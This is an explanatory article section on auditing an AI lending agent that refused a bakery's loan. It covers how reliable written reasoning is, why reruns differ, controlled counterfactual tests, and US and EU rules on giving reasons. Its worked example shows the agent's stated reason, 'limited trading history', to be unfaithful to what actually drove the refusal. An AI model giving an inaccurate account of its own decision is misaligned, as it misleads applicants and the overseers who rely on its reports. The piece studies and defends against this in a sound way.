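Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that answers depend more on the written steps in harder problems and in models trained for reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that on easier problems, a model may reach its answer long before it stops writing. The agent's written sums over 200 transactions may therefore be a useful clue, while a general phrase like "limited trading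 history" deserves more suspicion.

If the bank asks the agent afterwards why it refused the loan, the model will generate a new answer from whatever records the bank puts in the prompt. The answer could be just as plausible if those records were incomplete, so asking the agent does not solve the problem.

*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a better check, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and see whether the decision changes as that reasoning implies. For the bakery, that means rerunning the application with a longer trading history.

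### Why a rerun may differ

Running the same application again may produce a different decision for several reasons:

- Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Some hosted models give varying answers even at settings meant to prevent this.
- The supplier may have updated the model.
- The data may have changed. The credit report could show a new debt, or the agent's memory could contain new notes.
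- A tool that worked the first time may fail or reply late.

The outcome of the second run therefore does not show whether the original refusal was right.

Restoring a saved copy of the system removes some of these differences, but the copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states partway through test runs and restored each one several times. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model added randomness, but the tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

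The saved copies had not included the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. The final scores had always been the same, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem. A bank should compare a restored run with the original log step by step, because agreement between two restored runs is little evidence that either matches the original.

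### Changing one input at a time

Reading a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about causes need an experiment. The bank can run one in a test copy of its systems:

1. Restore the documents, records, policy, prompt and model version from just before the suspected error.
2. Run the application many times without changes, to see how often the agent refuses it.
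3. Change one input and run it the same number of times.
4. Repeat with a harmless change of similar length, in case any change to the prompt affects the result.

Suppose the bakery's application gives these results:

| Version | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Full payment descriptions | 1 |
| Trading history of ten years instead of two | 18 |
| Harmless text of similar length added | 17 |

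The full descriptions made a large difference, which is strong evidence that shortening them caused the refusal. Trading history made no visible difference, so the agent's stated reason looks wrong, but with only 20 runs, the bank could still miss an effect of 10 or even 20 percentage points. The two approvals in the unchanged version are also worth investigating, because they mean the applicant's result depended partly on chance.

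An agent's response to a statement can depend as much on the statement's source as on its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them unchanged as messages from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A bank could test whether the agent treats the same income figure differently when it appears to come from an officer.

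If the suspected error also changed the bank's records, correcting only the prompt would create a situation that could never have occurred. For example, the agent might see a successful identity check beside a hold it had placed because the check failed. The test should start before the error so the prompt and the records stay consistent.

These tests work only while the bank can still run the same model, because a newer model may behave differently. The affordability calculation is easier to check because ordinary software did it and anyone can repeat it exactly.

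### Reasons for refusal under US law

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants they refuse. The bakery's revenue is below $1 million a year, so the bank must notify the owner within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The bank must notify a larger business within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days.

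The reasons must be specific and include the main ones. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so the bakery's letter does not meet the requirement. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

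Decisions made with AI are not exempt. If the bank copied "limited trading history" from the agent's note into the letter, but trading history played no part in the refusal, the letter would be inaccurate. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" would correctly describe the bank's reason, even though the bank had the wrong income figure. The bank would still need to correct the figure and reconsider the application.

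### Meaningful information under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An officer confirmed the decision to refuse the bakery, so the bank might argue that the decision was not solely automated. That argument is weak if officers nearly always follow the agent. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to an agent's recommendation.

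In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

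A company that wants to protect trade secrets cannot simply refuse to explain a decision and must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

### Why a log is not an explanation

Sending the bakery's owner the full log would satisfy neither set of rules. She would have to search through dozens of steps, prompts and hashes for the reason, and the agent's note gives the wrong one. The log might also reveal the bank's fraud checks. The bank needs the log to check that its explanation is true, but someone still has to select the main reasons and state them in plain language.

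A poor explanation of the refusal might read:

> Our AI system assessed your application using a wide range of information. Your business did not achieve the required score. Factors included limited trading history and weak cash flow.

A good one, written before anyone had found the error, might read:

> We refused the loan because your debt payments would be too high for the $8,500 a month of income we counted. Your existing payments of $2,400 and the new payment of $1,291 would take 43% of that income, and our limit is 35%. You would have met this limit with an income of $10,546 a month. We did not count $3,500 a month labelled "Harbour St Bakery" because we treated it as transfers from your own account. If this is wrong, you can send us your card sales records, and a loan officer will review the decision.

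Regulation B does not require this much detail. But with these figures, the owner can see that the bank left out her card sales, and she can prove it with a document she already has.
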